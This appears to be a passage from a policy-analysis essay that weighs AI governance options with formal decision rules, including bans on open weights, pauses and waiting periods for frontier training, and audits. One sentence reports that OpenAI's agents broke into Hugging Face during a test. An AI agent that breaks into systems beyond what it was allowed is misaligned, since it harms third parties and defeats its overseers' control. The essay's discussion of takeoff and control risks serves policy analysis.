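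That delay is the most important input. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the most advanced models are at most a few months ahead of what the public can get, which suggests that the delay would be short. It could be even shorter because an American ban wouldn't bind developers abroad. If a foreign company published an equally capable model the same week, the ban would gain nothing, even if open models were far behind closed ones.

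With a three-month delay, staged release has the highest expected value when the chance of a fast takeoff is between 11% and 83%, which covers nearly all of the official's 10% to 60% range. If a ban caused a twelve-month delay, it would score −154 in a fast takeoff and overtake staged release once the chance of a fast takeoff reached 32%. But a 5% chance that control is abused would raise that threshold to about 44%.

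Maximin favours staged release if the list of futures includes abuse of control, and the ban if it doesn't. Minimax regret selects staged release either way, since the largest regret for that option is 8 points. With a twelve-month delay, minimax regret would switch to the ban only if the official left abuse off the list. Under robust decision-making, the ban fails because it loses 40 points in a slow takeoff, twice the limit. The precautionary principle also favours staged release, because waiting keeps the government's options open, while a ban might create powers that are hard to take back.

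Measuring the delay could overturn these results, but an average across many benchmarks would be a poor guide. Officials need to know the delay between the first closed model that gives real help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack and the first downloadable model that gives the same help. A short delay also makes staged release more useful, because closed models give early warning of what open ones will soon be able to do.

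The case against a ban also depends on how much defenders need open weights rather than closed models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. A hospital might get much of that protection from a closed model, if the company charges a reasonable price and lets the hospital test it. If closed access replaced most of what defenders lost, so that the ban scored 70 instead of 40 in a slow takeoff, the ban would overtake staged release at 50%. An official could test whether it does by giving open and closed models to matched security teams and comparing how many attacks each group stops.

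Concentration of power is harder to measure. Amodei wants his proposed law to apply only to companies whose models are the strongest or close to it, but he leaves regulators to set the threshold. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* points out that it is therefore unclear whether the law would cover start-ups and open-model developers. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried because he thinks capture usually happens slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is public and voters are wary of the industry.

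Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Amodei about open models all year, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Each man runs a company that could profit if his view prevails, so an official should give little weight to their predictions about competition. She would learn more by checking how easily customers can switch suppliers and whether outside researchers can examine closed models.

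### Slowing or pausing frontier training

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China alongside continued export controls. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that same day.

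Turning that agreement into a joint slowdown was harder. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles. Companies took some steps alone. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which its *People must remain in control of the future* says came at "a real competitive cost".

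On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei suggests a law could set this wait at 60 to 90 days for every company with powerful new models.

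A pause by one company delays the most advanced AI by no more than that company's lead. Suppose the leader is four weeks ahead and pauses for six. Its closest rival reaches the next level of capability four weeks later than the leader would have, and the leader gets there two weeks after the rival. If every company paused for six weeks, the delay would be six weeks. A pause by a company that isn't in the lead doesn't delay the most advanced AI.

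A company that pauses alone can still make its own models safer. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continue, so the company will make up some of the lost time. The 16% rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement is weak evidence that investors don't mind a short delay, because a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major stock index on the same day.

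A compulsory waiting period affects the frontier differently from a pause. Suppose researchers have to use the old model for the first part of a project. The extra time is then

length of wait × (1 − research speed with old model / research speed with new model).

If the old model makes research half as fast, a 14-day wait delays research by 7 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 45. If the old model makes research a tenth as fast, the delays are about 13 and 81 days. If the new model is no better at research, waiting causes no delay. The limit therefore delays research most when recursive self-improvement is strong. That makes it a hedge with little downside if self-improvement is weak, although a 90-day wait couldn't stop a fast takeoff by itself.

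If a year-long pause for everyone is also an option, the scores depend on whether rivals, including foreign ones, would obey it.

| Policy | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff, rivals comply | Fast takeoff, rivals evade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No pause | 80 | −250 | −250 |
| One company pauses for six weeks | 79 | −240 | −240 |
| Waiting period for all | 77 | −200 | −260 |
| Year-long pause for all | 50 | −130 | −290 |

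Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 30%. The one-company pause then has the highest expected value if the chance of compliance is below 41%, the waiting period if it is between 41% and 93%, and the year-long pause if it is above 93%. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 60%, the waiting period becomes the best option when the chance of compliance reaches 36%, and the year-long pause when it reaches 48%. Someone who expects a fast takeoff could therefore oppose a long pause because she distrusts the other parties, and an official who wants to change her mind should work on verification.

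Maximin selects the one-company pause, whose worst score is −240. If evasion weren't on the list, maximin would select the year-long pause. Minimax regret selects the year-long pause even with evasion on the list, because its largest regret is 50 points, compared with 70 for the waiting period and 110 for the one-company pause. That choice is fragile, because the waiting period would win if the year-long pause scored −315 under evasion instead of −290, or if an official judged a year-long pause impossible and removed it from the options.

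The year-long pause fails the test for robust decision-making because it can score 30 or 40 points lower than no pause. The waiting period passes, and an official could improve it by adding a rule that ends it automatically if inspectors find large-scale evasion. The precautionary principle also favours the waiting period, because governments can lift it. That recommendation would change if a few months' delay could give an authoritarian rival an irreversible lead.

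There is little sign yet that companies could verify each other's compliance. OpenAI suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. This could undermine cooperation even among companies that want it. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when participants didn't know exactly how much was enough, even among those who preferred to cooperate.

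A private agreement to slow down could also break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A statute could remove that problem and bind American companies that don't want to join. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump has resisted a slowdown, and a federal law wouldn't bind China.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant party. It's a good question, because such a pause would remove only the first of his three objections.

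Other critics think Amodei's proposals do too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial races are dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning. His objection applies more to voluntary pauses than to a law, since a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it becomes expensive.

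Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay implies a different objection, that a training pause would do little good and little harm. They think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed at which companies develop new methods matters much less. Evidence of serious damage from models that companies used only internally would weaken their view, and there is already some. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them for that purpose.

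The value of a pause also depends on what people do with the time. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* lists possible uses, such as learning to interpret what happens inside models, building a well-funded industry of independent auditors, and developing stronger ways to control AI systems. If six weeks of such work produced no measurable improvement in safety, the one-company pause would lose most of its 10-point advantage in a fast takeoff. If the pause also let a more careless rival take the lead, it could score worse than no pause.

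### Where the rules agree and disagree

The table assumes that audits work, that a ban on open weights gains three months, and that there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff and a 50% chance of compliance. The list of futures includes both abuse and evasion, but the expected-value result for open weights leaves out abuse.

| Rule | Audits and reports | Open weights | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
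| Expected value | Require | Staged release | Waiting period for all |
| Maximin | Require | Staged release | One-company pause |
| Precautionary principle | Require | Staged release | Waiting period for all |
| Minimax regret | Require | Staged release | Year-long pause for all |
| Robust decision-making | Require | Staged release | Waiting period for all |

The rules agree on audits because the possible gain is large compared with the cost, so a legislature should focus on whether auditors can do the job. They agree on open weights only because staged release is an option. If the government had to choose between open release and a ban, maximin would favour the ban unless abuse was among the outcomes considered, in which case it would favour open release.

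The three rules disagree on frontier training because each treats evasion differently. Maximin rejects both coordinated options because evasion would make them worse than a pause by one company. Minimax regret favours the year-long pause because missing the chance of a successful pause would cause more regret than trying one and failing. The expected-value result depends on an estimate of compliance, for which there is little evidence. Only this decision of the three requires officials to defend their choice of rule as well as their facts.

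### How to audit someone else's argument

An official can check most arguments about AI policy without building a table of her own.

1. **Name the rule.** An argument that multiplies a chance by a loss uses expected value. One that mentions only the worst outcome uses maximin or a strong form of precaution. Casar's case for a ban is close to the second kind, so she should ask him what happens if some countries ignore the ban.

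2. **Check whether the rule changes midway.** Amodei's warning about authoritarian states appeals to a worst case, while his point about AI's benefits fits expected value. He may use both, but he has to apply the worst case to his own waiting period as well, since it also gives those states time to catch up. His answer is that America has enough of a lead to afford reasonable precautions and other ways to restrain China. That is a fair answer, but it also weakens his objection to a somewhat longer pause.

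3. **Look for worst cases on one side only.** A supporter of a ban on open weights may describe an engineered pandemic in detail and assume that the companies holding the models will behave well. An opponent may describe a surveillance state and assume that nobody will misuse a published model. Asking each to estimate the other's worst case usually shows what they have left out.

4. **Look for a cheaper policy that the argument omits.** People who compare a ban on open weights with unrestricted release leave out staged release. People who compare a permanent ban on superintelligence with the present situation leave out audits and waiting periods.

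5. **Ask who bears the costs, and whether they could reasonably reject the grounds.** Large AI companies would pay for the Illinois audits, and two of the largest supported the bill. Shareholders bear most of the cost of a voluntary pause. With a year-long compulsory pause, some of the cost would fall on patients waiting for treatments that AI might have helped to find. They could reasonably reject a disputed forecast of extinction as the only reason for their wait. They would have less reason to object if the government could point to documented failures of control, explain what researchers would do with the year, and set a date for ending the pause unless new evidence justified extending it.
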